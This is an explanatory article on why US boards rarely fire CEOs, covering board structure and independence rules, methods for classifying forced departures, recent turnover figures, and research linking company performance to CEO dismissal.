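# CEO bargaining power over boards and why CEOs are rarely fired

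## Boards, chief executives and what it means to be forced out

A company listed on a US stock exchange has a board of directors, who meet a few times a year, and a chief executive officer (CEO), who runs the business from day to day. The board hires the CEO, sets their pay and can fire them, but boards openly dismiss few CEOs in any year. Researchers in economics, finance and law have studied the reasons for decades, and much of their work concerns CEO bargaining power, the influence a CEO gains over a board when the directors expect to do worse with someone else.

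### Who holds which power

State law sets the basic division of power, and Delaware is a leading state for incorporation. Under section 141 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the company or directs the people who do. Shareholders elect the directors. Holders of a majority of the shares can also remove directors without giving a reason, unless only part of the board is elected each year, in which case they normally need cause. Shareholders cannot dismiss the CEO. They have no right to manage the business, according to the corporate law textbook on Open Casebook, so a shareholder who wants a new CEO has to persuade the directors or replace them.

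Under Section 142, a company's bylaws or its board decide how the company chooses its officers and how long they serve. In practice, the board appoints and removes the CEO. The section sets no standard of failure for removing a CEO.

Boards do much of their work in committees. *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (Tonello 2025), a study from the Conference Board, a business research group, found that most boards have eight to twelve directors and three or four committees. The New York Stock Exchange's manual for listed companies (NYSE 2026) requires three. The nominating committee proposes candidates for director and oversees the evaluation of the board and management. The compensation committee judges the CEO's performance against goals and sets the CEO's pay. The audit committee oversees the accounts and the outside auditor. Only independent directors may sit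 on these committees, and they must also make up a majority of the board. A company in which one holder or group has more than half the votes is exempt from the requirements for an independent majority, a nominating committee and a compensation committee. Nasdaq, the other large US exchange, does not require a separate nominating committee.

### Inside, grey and independent directors

An inside director works for the company. An outside director has a main job elsewhere, or has retired from one, but may still depend on the company for business. *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*, a survey of the economic research by Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008), gives the examples of a lawyer or a banker whose clients include the company. Researchers call directors with such ties "grey" or affiliated. An independent director has no job at the company and no material business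 tie to it.

The New York exchange sets numerical limits for that last definition. A director fails the test if the company employed that person within the past three years, or paid the person more than $120,000 in any twelve months of that period, not counting directors' fees and pensions. An employee of another firm fails if that firm's trade with the company exceeded $1 million or 2% of the firm's own revenue, whichever is greater, in any of the last three years. A manager at a supplier with revenue of $500 million could therefore pass the numerical test even if the supplier sold the company $9 million of goods a year, because the limit would be $10 million. The board must also find that the director has no other material relationship with the company, but here the board is judging one of its own members.

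By these definitions, US boards have become much more independent. Adams and colleagues cite a count by Fich and Shivdasani of 508 large companies between 1989 and 1995, in which insiders held 30% of the seats on average and grey directors another 15%. Spencer Stuart (2025), an executive search firm, counts directors each year at the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. In its latest count, the average board has 10.7 members, 9.2 of them independent, and the CEO is the only non-independent director on 65% of boards. The two counts do not use identical definitions, so comparing them gives only a rough estimate of the change. Still, at most large companies, independent directors rather than the CEO's subordinates now hold the votes that could save a CEO.

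### When the CEO also chairs the board

The chair runs the board's meetings and usually shapes the agenda. At many companies, the CEO is also the chair. *CEO/Chair Leadership* (Tonello, 2026) puts the share in 2025 at 42% of the S&P 500 and 34% of the much broader Russell 3000. Spencer Stuart, using filings up to April 2025, found a share of 39% for the S&P 500, down from 73% in 2004.

Companies that combine the posts of CEO and chair mostly give practical reasons. Among Russell 3000 companies that combined them and explained why, 44% wrote in 2025 that the CEO knows the business best and so should set the agenda. Over 35% cited better communication with the board and better execution of strategy. Only 3 of the 65 new CEOs in the S&P 500 in 2025, and 9 of 353 in the Russell 3000, became chair on arrival, so most who hold both posts took on the second one later. Adams and colleagues suggest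 that boards may give CEOs the title of chair as a reward for good results. If so, the title partly reflects influence the CEO already had.

Combining the posts of chief executive and chair does not clearly hurt shareholders. Fortune (2023) reported research by Goergen in which share prices rose when companies facing volatile conditions combined the posts, while investors in mature companies with large market shares preferred an independent chair. Share prices reflect what investors expected, which may not be what happened. Adams and colleagues caution more generally that a board structure that looks weak may be the least bad answer to a problem outsiders cannot see, and that a law against it could push the company into a worse structure.

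A CEO who also chairs the board runs the meetings where directors would discuss dismissing the CEO. Boards with this arrangement therefore commonly appoint a lead independent director, who presides when the independent directors meet alone and reports their views to the CEO.

### Acting for shareholders with other people's money

A principal-agent problem arises when one party (the agent) acts for another (the principal) but has different interests and better information. A listed company has two such relationships. The directors act for the shareholders, and the CEO acts under the directors. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) defined the resulting losses as "agency costs" and tied them to the separation of ownership from control. They began with a much older statement of the problem, a passage in which Adam Smith doubted that directors in charge of "other people's money"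 would guard it as carefully as partners guard their own.

Directors know less than the CEO because they meet infrequently and because most of what they read before a meeting comes from people who report to the CEO. S&P 500 boards met 7.1 times on average in Spencer Stuart's latest count. Ravina and Sapienza, in work that Adams and colleagues describe, measured the gap by comparing what independent directors and insiders earned when they traded their own companies' shares. Both groups earned more than market movements would explain, but the insiders earned more, as one would expect if they knew more.

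Making a board more independent does not necessarily close the information gap between it and the CEO. In Adams and Ferreira's model, a CEO who tells the board more gets better advice but also makes it easier for the board to take over decisions. If the board is independent enough, the CEO does better by withholding information.

Directors also bear little of the loss when they keep a poor CEO. If the wrong CEO lowers the value of a hypothetical $20 billion company by 5%, shareholders together lose $1 billion. A director with $2 million of the shares loses $100,000, less than a third of the $336,352 that Spencer Stuart gives as a director's average annual pay. Paying directors in shares narrows the gap somewhat, and Adams and colleagues cite Perry's finding that poor results were more likely to lead to a CEO's departure when outside directors had incentive pay. They note that this may instead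 be because such directors had fewer personal ties to the CEO.

The courts add only modest pressure on directors to fire a CEO. Directors owe the company and its shareholders duties of loyalty and care, but the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that judges defer to the business decisions of directors who meet those duties. Keeping a mediocre CEO after an honest discussion is very different from the extreme cases in which directors have had to pay personally. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Enron's directors paid investors $13 million of their own money and WorldCom's paid $18 million.

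Many directors may not see dismissal as central to their job. In a survey by Demb and Neubauer from the early 1990s, 75% of directors said they set strategy and overall direction, and only 26% mentioned succession or hiring and firing top managers. Only about 4% of the respondents were American, so the figures are weak evidence about US boards today.

### The right to dismiss and the ability to do it

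A board has an almost absolute legal right to dismiss its CEO. In practice, it also needs information, a majority, a successor, and investors and staff who will tolerate the change. A hypothetical company with a board of ten shows how each of these can be missing.

The CEO chairs this ten-member board. One director is a banker whose bank lends to the company, and the other eight are independent. Profits have fallen for two years. Under the default rules in the Delaware Code, six directors make a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so four votes could in principle remove the CEO if only six directors attend. If all ten attend, removal takes six votes, which must come from the other nine directors because the CEO will presumably vote to stay.

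Suppose first that the directors cannot tell what went wrong. The CEO blames the price of raw materials, and the finance chief, who reports to the CEO, presents figures that fit this account. Some directors suspect that the real cause is a botched factory closure, but to find out they would have to commission their own inquiry, which would reveal their doubts to the CEO. The law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, so they are under little legal pressure to investigate, and they wait for another quarter's results.

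Now suppose the evidence is clear and seven of the nine have privately concluded that the CEO should go, but none of them knows what the others think. Adams and colleagues describe a model by Warther in which a director who criticizes the CEO risks losing the board seat if the others disagree, so all seven may stay silent. They also can't settle the matter quietly on paper, because Delaware lets a board act without a meeting only if every member consents, and the CEO is a member. Somebody has to raise the subject first, and then raise it again at a meeting with the CEO present.

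A board with both the evidence and the votes to fire a CEO may still have nobody to appoint, for example if the CEO's deputy left last year and an outside search would take months. In Spencer Stuart's survey of directors who chair nominating committees, 84% reported an emergency plan or a named interim successor, but 69% spent ten hours or less a year on succession. An interim successor can keep the company running while the board searches, but ten hours a year gives directors little time to judge whether they would end up with a better CEO.

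Finally, suppose the board has a good candidate ready, but its largest shareholder likes the current CEO and threatens to vote the directors out. The head of sales and two senior engineers also say they will leave if the CEO does. The directors can still replace the CEO, and may be right to, but they could end up running a damaged company or losing their seats.

The board always had the right to dismiss the chief executive. The exchange's independence rules make it easier to get the votes for dismissal, since eight of these directors have no business with the company to protect. The rules do much less to give directors the information they lack, and nothing to provide a successor.

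### Counting the departures that boards impose

Suppose the seven directors do discover that they agree, and one of them tells the CEO over dinner that she will lose the vote. She resigns the next morning, and the company announces that she wants more time with her family. She has been forced out, even though the board never voted.

Researchers call a CEO's departure forced turnover when the board or the shareholders imposed it, and they have to identify such cases from public information. Adams and colleagues note that companies often give a face-saving reason instead of the real one. Any count of forced departures therefore relies on judgements about private conversations, and a count limited to open dismissals will miss people like the CEO in the example.

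Two further terms distinguish the reasons a board might keep a CEO it could remove. Bargaining power is the CEO's capacity to win concessions because the board expects to do worse with a successor. If the directors of the invented company honestly believe that any available replacement would earn the company $50 million a year less, they serve shareholders by keeping the CEO, and perhaps by paying her more. Entrenchment is protection from dismissal beyond what serves shareholders. A CEO is entrenched if a replacement would earn the company $50 million a year more, but she stays because the directors are her friends or dread a confrontation. The two boards look the same from outside. Bargaining power can also lead to entrenchment, since a CEO in a strong position may ask for friendlier directors, who remain on the board after her results have worsened.

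A low rate of dismissal is therefore hard to interpret. Boards may choose well and seldom have a failure to correct. Replacing a CEO may lose so much knowledge and cause so much disruption that a sensible board tolerates a good deal of disappointment first. Or directors may lack the information and votes to act, or have both and prefer not to. Shareholders have much to complain about only in the last case, so it matters how much of the low rate each explanation accounts for.

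## How many CEO departures are dismissals

A company that fires its CEO can usually avoid admitting it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires a listed company to report a CEO's departure within four business days. exechange, a firm that researches CEO exits, explains in *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025) that the company must give the date but not the reason. The company has to describe a dispute only if the CEO also sits on the board and either leaves it over a disagreement about the business or is removed from it for cause. exechange studied 2,705 departures from Russell 3000 companies between 2017 and 2025, and in about 31% of them the company announced no reason.

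When Starbucks replaced Laxman Narasimhan as CEO in August 2024, after 17 months, it announced that he was "stepping down". In a filing the next day, the company called his exit a termination "without cause" and denied any disagreement with him.

Both the company and the departing CEO usually gain from a vague announcement. Employment contracts tend to limit "cause" to conduct such as fraud or embezzlement, and a company that cites cause may have to defend the claim in court. *A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018* (Gentry, Harrison and colleagues, 2021) adds that a forced departure might invalidate the CEO's noncompete agreement. It also quotes Wiersema and Zhang's view that many companies call an exit voluntary so that the CEO keeps a retirement and severance package.

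*What Does CEO Turnover Data Tell Us About Succession Planning?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) points out that uncertainty about which departures were forced weakens research on whether boards act too slowly. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, with access to private board minutes, found forced departures that nobody could have identified from public information.

### Parrino's procedure

Many academic studies sort departures with some version of a procedure that Parrino (1997), in *CEO turnover and outside succession*, introduced. exechange's *Research*, a review of the available methods, sets out the steps, which amount to the following:

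1. If the Wall Street Journal reports that the company fired the CEO or forced the CEO out, or that the CEO left over unspecified policy differences, the departure is forced, whatever the CEO's age.
2. Any other departure of a CEO aged 60 or over is voluntary.
3. If the CEO is under 60, the departure is forced unless the newspaper gives the reason as death, poor health or another job, inside or outside the company. A retirement is also exempt, but only if the company announced it at least six months ahead.
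4. The researcher then searches the wider press for each departure that step 3 made forced. It becomes voluntary if the CEO took a comparable job elsewhere or left for personal or business reasons unrelated to the company.

The CEO in the earlier example learned over dinner that she would lose the vote and resigned the next morning, saying she wanted to spend more time with her family. If she is 58, the method correctly classifies her departure as forced. Step 1 does not apply because no newspaper reports a firing. Step 3 classifies the departure as forced because she is under 60 and family is not an exempt reason. A press search then finds no new job or convincing private reason, so the classification stands.

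If she were 61, the same dinner and announcement would count as a voluntary departure. So would a retirement that she announced in March and took in October, even if the board had insisted on it. Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, used a version of this rule that also exempts CEOs who stay on as chair or become chair.

Hermalin and Weisbach, whom exechange quotes, think the departures the procedure marks as forced probably were, and that its main error is missing people who left quietly under pressure. Fee and colleagues are more critical. The press rarely reports open firings, so the classification depends heavily on age, and a CEO of 59 and a CEO of 60 who leave in identical circumstances end up in opposite groups. They also suspect that journalists more readily call a departure forced when the company has done badly, which would make dismissals look more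 closely tied to company performance than they are.

### Reason codes and the Push-out Score

Gentry and colleagues tried to replace such rules with case-by-case reading. They collected news reports and company filings on 4,141 departures. Coders, most of them supervised students, classified each departure as death, illness, dismissal for job performance, dismissal for personal conduct, retirement, a new opportunity, "other" (mergers and interim CEOs, for example) or missing information. They assumed a departure was voluntary unless they found enough evidence otherwise. When an independent coder recoded 200 cases, 87% of the codes matched. The database links to the sources for each decision, and Gentry and colleagues invite corrections on its page, *Open Sourced Database for CEO Dismissal 1992-2018* (2021).

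The team then compared its codes with three datasets behind earlier published studies. Pairs of datasets disagreed in 10% to 25% of cases about whether a departure was a dismissal. One dataset listed Ray Irani's exit as CEO of Occidental Petroleum as voluntary because he was 75 and remained chair, although large investors had been demanding change. Another listed Donald Peterson's exit from Avaya as voluntary because he stayed on as chair for about two months. Avaya had just reported a quarterly profit of $44 million, down from $194 million a year earlier.

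exechange's Push-out Score runs from 0 to 10 and counts how many of nine warning signs are present:

- oddities in the form of the announcement
- oddities in its language
- an unusual age for leaving
- short notice
- short tenure
- a poor share price
- an unclear reason
- difficult circumstances
- problems with the succession

An openly forced exit gets a score of 10 from exechange, which treats a score above 5 as strong reason to suspect pressure and a score of 8 or more as a forced departure. Narasimhan's exit from Starbucks scored 9.

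Suppose the invented CEO, aged 58, had spent ten years in the job and received a warm, conventional farewell, but the share price and profits had fallen and the company had no permanent successor. She would get points for age, notice, share price, reason, circumstances and succession. Her total of 6 would suggest pressure but would be too low to count as a forced exit, whereas Parrino's procedure would classify her exit as forced. In the Gentry database, her code would depend on whether journalists had linked her exit to the falling profits.

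The Push-out Score draws on more evidence than Parrino's procedure, but its formula is proprietary. The score also includes the share price, so using it to test whether weak share prices lead to dismissals would be partly circular.

The Conference Board's *CEO Succession Practices* (2019) classifies a departure as a dismissal only if the CEO is under 64 and other conditions are met. The Conference Board counted 12 dismissals in the S&P 500 in 2018, and HR Dive reports 59 CEO openings in the index that year. The table compares the results of the different methods. The Gentry share excludes departures coded as "other" or missing.

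| Who counted | Companies and period | Share of departures classed as forced |
|---|---|---|
| Fourteen earlier studies that Jenter and Lewellen list | Various | 13–21% |
| Jenter and Lewellen, with Parrino's procedure | S&P 500, MidCap and SmallCap companies, 1993–2010 | 24% |
| The Conference Board | S&P 500, 2018 | 20% |
| Gentry and colleagues | S&P 1500, 2000–2018 | 30% |
| exechange | Russell 3000, 2017–2025 | 33% |

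Some of the spread comes from differences between companies and periods, but counts for the same year sometimes differ too. For 2017, the Gentry codes give 31% and the Push-out Score gives 19%, although both give about 37% for 2018.

### From shares of departures to yearly rates

A CEO's yearly risk of dismissal also depends on how many CEOs leave for any reason. *How Has CEO Turnover Changed?* (Kaplan and Minton, 2006) covers Fortune 500 companies from 1992 to 2005. In an average year, 11.8% of CEOs left companies that remained listed. Including takeovers, bankruptcies and delistings, turnover averaged 14.9% a year over the whole period and 16.5% from 1998 onwards. The paper counts the CEO of an acquired company as having left unless that person went on to run the combined firm.

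A takeover can end the career of a CEO whom the board would have kept, so total turnover measures the riskiness of the job better than it measures what boards do. Kaplan and Minton estimate that 15% to 25% of CEO departures from companies that stayed listed were forced, which is about 2% to 3% of CEOs a year. Jenter and Lewellen, using Parrino's procedure, estimate 2.8%.

exechange's recent numbers cover a wider range. It counted 48 forced exits in 2017 and a record 134 in 2024, or about 1.6% and 4.5% of the roughly 3,000 companies in the index. Even in the record year, then, more than 95% of these companies did not force out a CEO by exechange's definition.

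### Record turnover in 2025

About one in nine CEOs at 1,500 of the largest listed US companies lost or gave up the job in 2025, the highest rate since at least 2010, according to Spencer Stuart data in *Companies Are Replacing CEOs in Record Numbers* (Hindustan Times, 2026), a reprinted Wall Street Journal report. Fortune (2026) quoted Dirk Jenter, the finance professor who wrote the study with Lewellen, calling the turnover "clearly a sign of stress".

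The record turnover total includes every kind of exit, so it doesn't show that firings are also at a record. The Wall Street Journal's recent examples range from CarMax, which ousted Bill Nash in November 2025 during a sales slump, to Berkshire Hathaway, where Warren Buffett handed over to a successor he had named years before. Enrique Lores left HP because PayPal hired him as its CEO. Fortune reported that 48% of new CEOs in 2025 had been chief operating officers or presidents, up from 40% in 2024. That is consistent with planned handovers, but a board that fires its CEO in a hurry may also promote the deputy.

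exechange classed 39.8% of departures in 2025 as forced, slightly below its record of 41.6% in 2024, which was also the year with the most forced exits. The two firms track different sets of companies, but on their figures turnover peaked in 2025 and firing a year earlier. Pressure on boards was certainly high. Fortune (2025) reported a count by the bank Barclays in which a record 27 CEOs of major global companies left after campaigns by activist investors in 2024, with 2025 on course to exceed it.

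Whether 2025 set a record depends on the sample. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts exits at a much broader range of US organisations, including hospitals and non-profits. Its *2025 CEO Turnover Report* shows that exits fell 9% to 2,032, even though those at public companies reached a record. The decline has continued in 2026, with 1,040 exits in the first seven months, down 23% on the same period of 2025 and the fewest since 2022 (*July CEO Exits Fall to 120*, 2026). Exits at public companies were also behind their 2025 pace at the end of June (*June CEO exits ease to 138*, 2026).

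The number of new CEOs at the largest companies has changed little. *Global CEO Turnover Index* (O'Kelley, Sanderson and Combe, 2026) reports how many new S&P 500 CEOs had run a listed company before, and what share of all new S&P 500 CEOs they made up. Dividing the number by the share gives a total of about 22 new CEOs in the first quarter of 2026, 20 in the same quarter of 2025 and 22 in the same quarter of 2024.

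### Departures that better results would have prevented

Jenter and Lewellen define a performance-induced departure as one that would not have happened had performance been good, regardless of who ended the relationship. They estimate how many such departures there are without classifying individual cases. The definition includes a CEO who retires early because the shares have collapsed, but not a successful CEO whom the board fires over a private scandal.

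The main sample covers 2,977 US companies between 1993 and 2011, with 2,727 CEO departures in 23,399 CEO-years, or 11.7% a year. The performance measure is the company's share returns relative to its industry, adjusted for volatility and usually averaged over about three years.

Their first method assumes that no departure in the best-performing tenth of cases has anything to do with performance. In that group, 7.7% of CEOs leave each year, after allowing for age, tenure and company size. Jenter and Lewellen take this as the background rate, P(other), and attribute any excess at a lower level of performance, x, to worse results:

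P(induced at x) = [P(all at x) − P(other)] / [1 − P(other)]

The denominator excludes the 7.7% of CEOs who would have left that year anyway. In the worst-performing tenth, 18.7% leave, so the formula gives (18.7 − 7.7) / (100 − 7.7), or about 12%. Averaged over all levels of performance, the rate is 4.4% a year, which is 38% of all departures.

Unlike the first method, the second allows for some performance-related departures even among the best performers. It fits two separate departure processes to the data, one unaffected by performance and one whose rate falls smoothly towards zero as performance improves. By this estimate, an average of 6.4% of CEOs a year leave because of performance, which is 55% of all departures. The rate is 13.3% at the 5th percentile of performance and 2.1% at the 95th. In simulated data, the second method recovered the true rates almost exactly, while the first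 slightly underestimated them. But Jenter and Lewellen built the simulation from the second method's assumptions, so it cannot show that real departures follow them.

The bar for "good" performance is high. The first method sets it at returns in the top tenth relative to the industry, and the second has no fixed cutoff. A departure therefore counts as performance-induced if the CEO had ordinary results but would have stayed after spectacular ones, though few people would call that CEO a failure. The approach also cannot separate a board's pressure from a CEO's own discouragement, or from an illness that first hurts the company and then leads the CEO to retire.

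Other errors make the estimate too low. If rivals hire away some of the most successful CEOs, the background rate is too high, although other work by Cziraki and Jenter suggests this is rare. Boards also judge CEOs on information that share returns do not capture. And once investors expect a replacement, the share price may rise, which hides part of the poor performance.

The strongest evidence that the usual counts miss some dismissals is that the departures Parrino's procedure classifies as voluntary are more common when performance is poor. They rise from 6.8% of CEOs a year above the 95th percentile of performance to 13.7% below the 5th. If these departures were unrelated to results, they should be equally common at every level of performance. The procedure classifies almost no departures of CEOs aged 60 or older as forced, yet these CEOs also leave much more often after poor results.

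If 11% of CEOs leave each year, roughly the 2025 rate, and 38% to 55% of those departures are due to performance, then about 4% to 6% of CEOs leave each year because of performance. Among 1,500 companies, that is 63 to 91 of the 165 CEOs who leave. A forced turnover rate of 2% to 3% would mean 30 to 45. The 38% to 55% range comes from data that end in 2011, so this example illustrates the gap between the two counts and is not an estimate for 2025.

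The age rule also exaggerates entrenchment. Under Parrino's procedure, the forced rate falls from 4.6% in a CEO's second year to 1.0% from the seventeenth year on, which earlier researchers took as a sign that CEOs become harder to remove. But long-serving CEOs are mostly older, and the procedure treats older CEOs' exits as voluntary. The performance-induced rate falls only from 7.0% to 5.3% over the same span. Jenter and Lewellen conclude that entrenchment is limited. Their figures rule out the idea that long-serving CEOs are safe whatever their results, but boards might still keep many of them longer than shareholders would like.

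### How slowly boards learn

Economists often picture a board as a statistician who starts with a rough guess about the CEO's ability and revises it as each year's results arrive. If ability never changes, and the starting guess is set at zero, the board's estimate after t years is

estimate = [r / (p + rt)] × (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₜ)

where x₁ to xₜ are the yearly results, p is the precision of the first guess and r is the precision of one year's results as a sign of ability. Every year gets the same weight, and that weight shrinks as the years accumulate. If p equals r, the first year's result has a weight of one half, but after nine years each result has a weight of only one tenth. A bad ninth year should therefore barely move the board.

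Jenter and Lewellen found that company results from three years before had less than a third as much influence on whether a CEO left as results from one year before, and results from four years before had almost none. The influence of recent results also declined little over a CEO's first ten years. If a CEO's ability is constant, boards are still unsure of it after a decade.

The alternative is that ability changes, or that boards act as if it does. Ability here includes the fit between the CEO and the company, which a new technology or strategy can upset even if the person hasn't changed. The board then has to give older results less weight. If one year's change adds as much uncertainty as the board already had, the board should give the previous year's result half the weight of the latest one. Jenter and Lewellen can match the data only with changes large enough to cancel out what boards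 learn each year.

That is a lot of change, and Jenter and Lewellen accept that other explanations are possible. Boards might judge CEOs on recent results to keep them working hard, whatever the boards believe about their ability. Some CEOs may quit after a bad year, but this cannot fully explain the patterns, because they also appeared when Jenter and Lewellen looked only at forced departures.

Jenter and Lewellen also examined 412 CEOs who were in office at the end of a period of corporate misconduct, such as false accounts or the backdating of share options. The misconduct raised the yearly rate of performance-induced departures from 6.2% to 16.5%. The arrival of an activist investor raised it from 6.3% to 11.9%. Neither event had a statistically significant effect on departures unrelated to performance, meaning there was no clear increase among companies with very high returns. Such cases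 are few, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Still, Jenter and Lewellen concluded that boards seem willing to forgive misconduct when results are good enough.

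## How much performance affects the chance of dismissal

Researchers have found in many samples that poor results make a CEO more likely to leave, whichever kinds of departure they count. They disagree about how strong the effect is and whether boards punish CEOs for bad luck as well as bad management.

### From share returns to a yearly risk

Most studies use a logit regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no event. Each observation is one company in one year. The outcome is 1 if the CEO left during that year and 0 if not, and the main explanatory variable is the company's performance in the year before. The model has the form

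p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = a + b × performance + controls

Here p is the probability that the CEO leaves, and the controls include the CEO's age and tenure and the company's size. If b is negative, worse performance makes departure more likely. A change of d in performance multiplies the odds of departure, p / (1 − p), by e^(b × d), so b is not itself a change in probability.

Researchers usually measure performance by share returns. Past returns barely predict future ones, so a bad year for the shares is new information about the company. Accounting profits are more predictable because a very bad year tends to be followed by a less bad one, and a board that knows this should discount part of a fall in profits. Researchers normally compare either measure with that of other companies in the industry. Share returns also include a few very large gains and losses that can dominate an estimate,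 so some researchers take logarithms or rank the companies instead.

Fee, Hadlock and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Models of CEO Turnover*, tried many of these choices on the same 60,816 company-years of data from 1991 to 2007. They left out financial firms and utilities, as well as CEOs who died, fell ill, lost the job in an acquisition or moved straight to an executive post elsewhere. They then counted the remaining departures in three ways. The table gives yearly rates for companies sorted by share returns relative to their industry.

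| Departures counted | All companies | Best-performing fifth | Worst-performing fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All remaining departures | 11.2% | 8.5% | 16.3% |
| Those with a severance or similar payment (S&P 1500 only) | 4.8% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| Those the press described as forced | 1.0% | 0.5% | 1.8% |

Fee and colleagues prefer the broadest count of dismissals. Among CEOs who left before age 60, only about 5% became one of the top four executives at another company in the data within four years. CEOs whom the press did not describe as forced out fared no better than those it did. If most of them had left by choice, more should have had good jobs to go to, although some presumably chose to retire.

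Suppose a CEO has a 10% chance of leaving in a year after the shares have performed as the industry's returns would predict. If the shares had instead ended that year at half the predicted price, the chance would be about 14.5%, based on the coefficient of −0.605 that Fee and colleagues estimate for all departures. Half the predicted price is a shortfall of 0.69 on the logarithmic scale, so z rises by 0.605 × 0.69, or 0.42. The odds therefore rise by a factor of e^0.42, or 1.52, from 0.111 to 0.169.

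For departures that the press described as forced, the coefficient is −1.125, nearly twice as large. If the CEO's starting risk is 1%, the same collapse more than doubles it, to about 2.2%, but that means only about one more CEO in a hundred is openly forced out. For this reason, Fee and colleagues warn against comparing such ratios across definitions. A rise from 8% to 16% involves many more CEOs than a rise from 0.5% to 2.5%, even though the second is proportionally much larger.

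### Why most poor performers stay

The coefficient for all departures is 23 times its standard error, the usual measure of how far chance could have moved an estimate, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Yet 84% of CEOs in the worst-performing fifth of companies did not leave in the following year. The effect is modest, but researchers can measure it very precisely because they have more than 50,000 observations.

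If a company stayed in the bottom fifth of performance for three years and its CEO's risk of dismissal remained at 16.3% each year, the CEO would have a 59% chance of still being in office at the end.

Boards looked even weaker in the early research. Warner, Watts and Wruck (1988), in one of the first studies to link share returns to changes in top management, classed 20% of CEO departures as forced. Jenter and Lewellen reviewed that paper and six others published between 1985 and 2001. In these studies, a CEO in the bottom tenth for performance was 2 to 6 percentage points more likely to be forced out in a year than one in the top tenth, depending on the sample and how performance was measured. Jensen and Murphy concluded in 1990 that the threat of dismissal gave CEOs little incentive to perform well.

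Jenter and Lewellen's own estimate of forced turnover, using Parrino's procedure, is somewhat higher but still low for companies in serious trouble. At the 5th percentile of performance, meaning a company has done worse than 95% of the sample over about three years, 7.3% of CEOs are forced out in a year. That is well below the rate of performance-induced departures that Jenter and Lewellen estimate at the same level.

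In *Outside directors and CEO turnover*, Weisbach (1988) found a closer link between poor performance and CEO departures at companies where outsiders dominated the board. Researchers commonly test for such a difference by adding a regression term that multiplies performance by an indicator for an outsider-dominated board. If the hypothetical coefficients are −0.4 on performance and −0.3 on the product, the turnover-performance sensitivity is −0.7 for outsider-dominated boards and −0.4 for others.

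Boards with many outside directors respond more strongly to measured performance, probably in part because directors find it easier to remove a CEO they do not work for. But outsiders also know less about the company than insiders do, so they may rely on share prices and published profits, while insiders act on things that researchers cannot observe. A board could then respond more strongly to measured performance without judging its CEO any better. Companies with many outside directors may also differ from others in ways that affect how long their CEOs last.

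### Filtering out luck

A board may keep a CEO after a terrible year because it thinks the year was not the CEO's fault. Suppose the price of fuel jumps, airline shares fall by 20% on average, and one airline's shares fall by 30%. Every airline faced the same fuel price, so the board can learn much about its own CEO only from the extra 10 percentage points. If the shares had fallen by 15%, the CEO would have deserved some credit, even though shareholders lost money.

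Relative performance evaluation means judging a CEO's results against those of other companies in the industry, an idea that follows from work Bengt Holmström published in 1982. To test whether boards do this, researchers run two regressions. The first uses the industry's return to predict each company's return, which splits the company's return into a part the industry explains and a part it does not. The second estimates how each part affects the chance that the CEO leaves. If boards filter out industry luck completely, the part the industry explains should have no effect. Gibbons and Murphy reported this result in 1990.

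Contrary to a study from twenty-five years earlier, *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation* (Jenter and Kanaan, 2015) found that CEOs were more likely to be forced out when their industry did badly. Jenter and Kanaan classed 875 of 3,365 CEO departures between 1993 and 2009 as forced. A fall in industry performance from the 90th to the 10th percentile doubled the probability that a CEO would be forced out. The performance of the whole stock market had a smaller effect. In their *Internet Appendix* (2014), the industry effect remained about as large when they allowed each industry, and then each company, its own sensitivity to its peers.

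Boards may be mistakenly blaming CEOs for their industry's troubles, but Jenter and Kanaan also consider reasons why sensible boards might fire more CEOs in a slump. A downturn can test skills that did not matter before, so a board learns more about its CEO in a bad year than in a good one. And in an industry with only a few large competitors, a CEO's decisions may affect the whole industry's results, so those results may not be entirely luck.

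One study found that industry performance had little effect on the chance of dismissal for CEOs who were beating their peers, but a large effect for those who were trailing them. This fits the idea that a CEO's ability is easier to judge in a downturn, since trailing the industry in a boom may be a weak sign of poor management.

However, a board would produce the same pattern if it ignored the industry and fired any CEO whose shares lost more than 30% in a year. Suppose the industry gains 20% in a good year and loses 20% in a slump. A CEO whose shares beat the industry by 10 points returns +30% or −10% and is safe in both cases. A CEO whose shares trail it by 15 points returns +5% or −35% and is fired only in the slump. The difference between leaders and laggards therefore cannot show whether boards are learning from downturns or failing to allow for them.

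### Whether the industry effect is real

Fee and colleagues doubt that CEOs are more likely to lose their jobs when their industry performs poorly. In their data, 11.4% of CEOs left each year in the worst-performing fifth of industries and 11.6% in the best-performing fifth. They ran nine regressions, combining three definitions of departure with three measures of returns. Poor industry performance predicted more departures in only one, which used press reports to identify forced departures and measured raw returns. These choices were the closest to Jenter and Kanaan's. When Fee and colleagues kept the press reports but used the logarithms or ranks of returns, or replaced the logit with a linear model, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

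They also tested the method on 1,000 artificial sets of departures in which the company's own performance mattered and the industry's did not, analysing each with a logit and raw returns. At the 5% significance level, about 50 sets should have shown an industry effect by chance, but 258 did. The rate of false positives was even higher when they modelled the artificial departures on those the press described as forced. Because a logit is nonlinear, the industry variable can pick up some of the error if the researcher measures the company's performance on a different scale from the one that drives departures.

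This is a serious problem for Jenter and Kanaan's result, but how serious depends on the type of departure. For all departures combined, Fee and colleagues estimate an industry coefficient of −0.013 with a standard error of 0.071, so any true effect is unlikely to be more than about a quarter as large as the effect of the company's own performance. Their estimate is much less precise for departures that the press described as forced. In the sample most like Jenter and Kanaan's, with logarithmic returns, the industry coefficient is −0.609 with a standard error of 0.482, so the true effect could plausibly be zero or nearly as large as that of the company's own performance.

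Boards do not seem to part with many more CEOs when their industry does badly. They might still fire more of them openly, or journalists might be more willing to call a departure forced when the whole industry is in trouble. Either would raise the number of firings in counts based on press reports without changing how many CEOs leave.

The clearest exception is the financial crisis. Fee and colleagues found that poor industry performance predicted departures among financial firms between 2008 and 2011 under two of their three definitions, even after the checks that had removed the effect elsewhere. CEOs of these firms left about twice as often in 2008 as in the other three years. The firms may have needed a different kind of manager, or governments and regulators may have wanted new CEOs after the bailouts.

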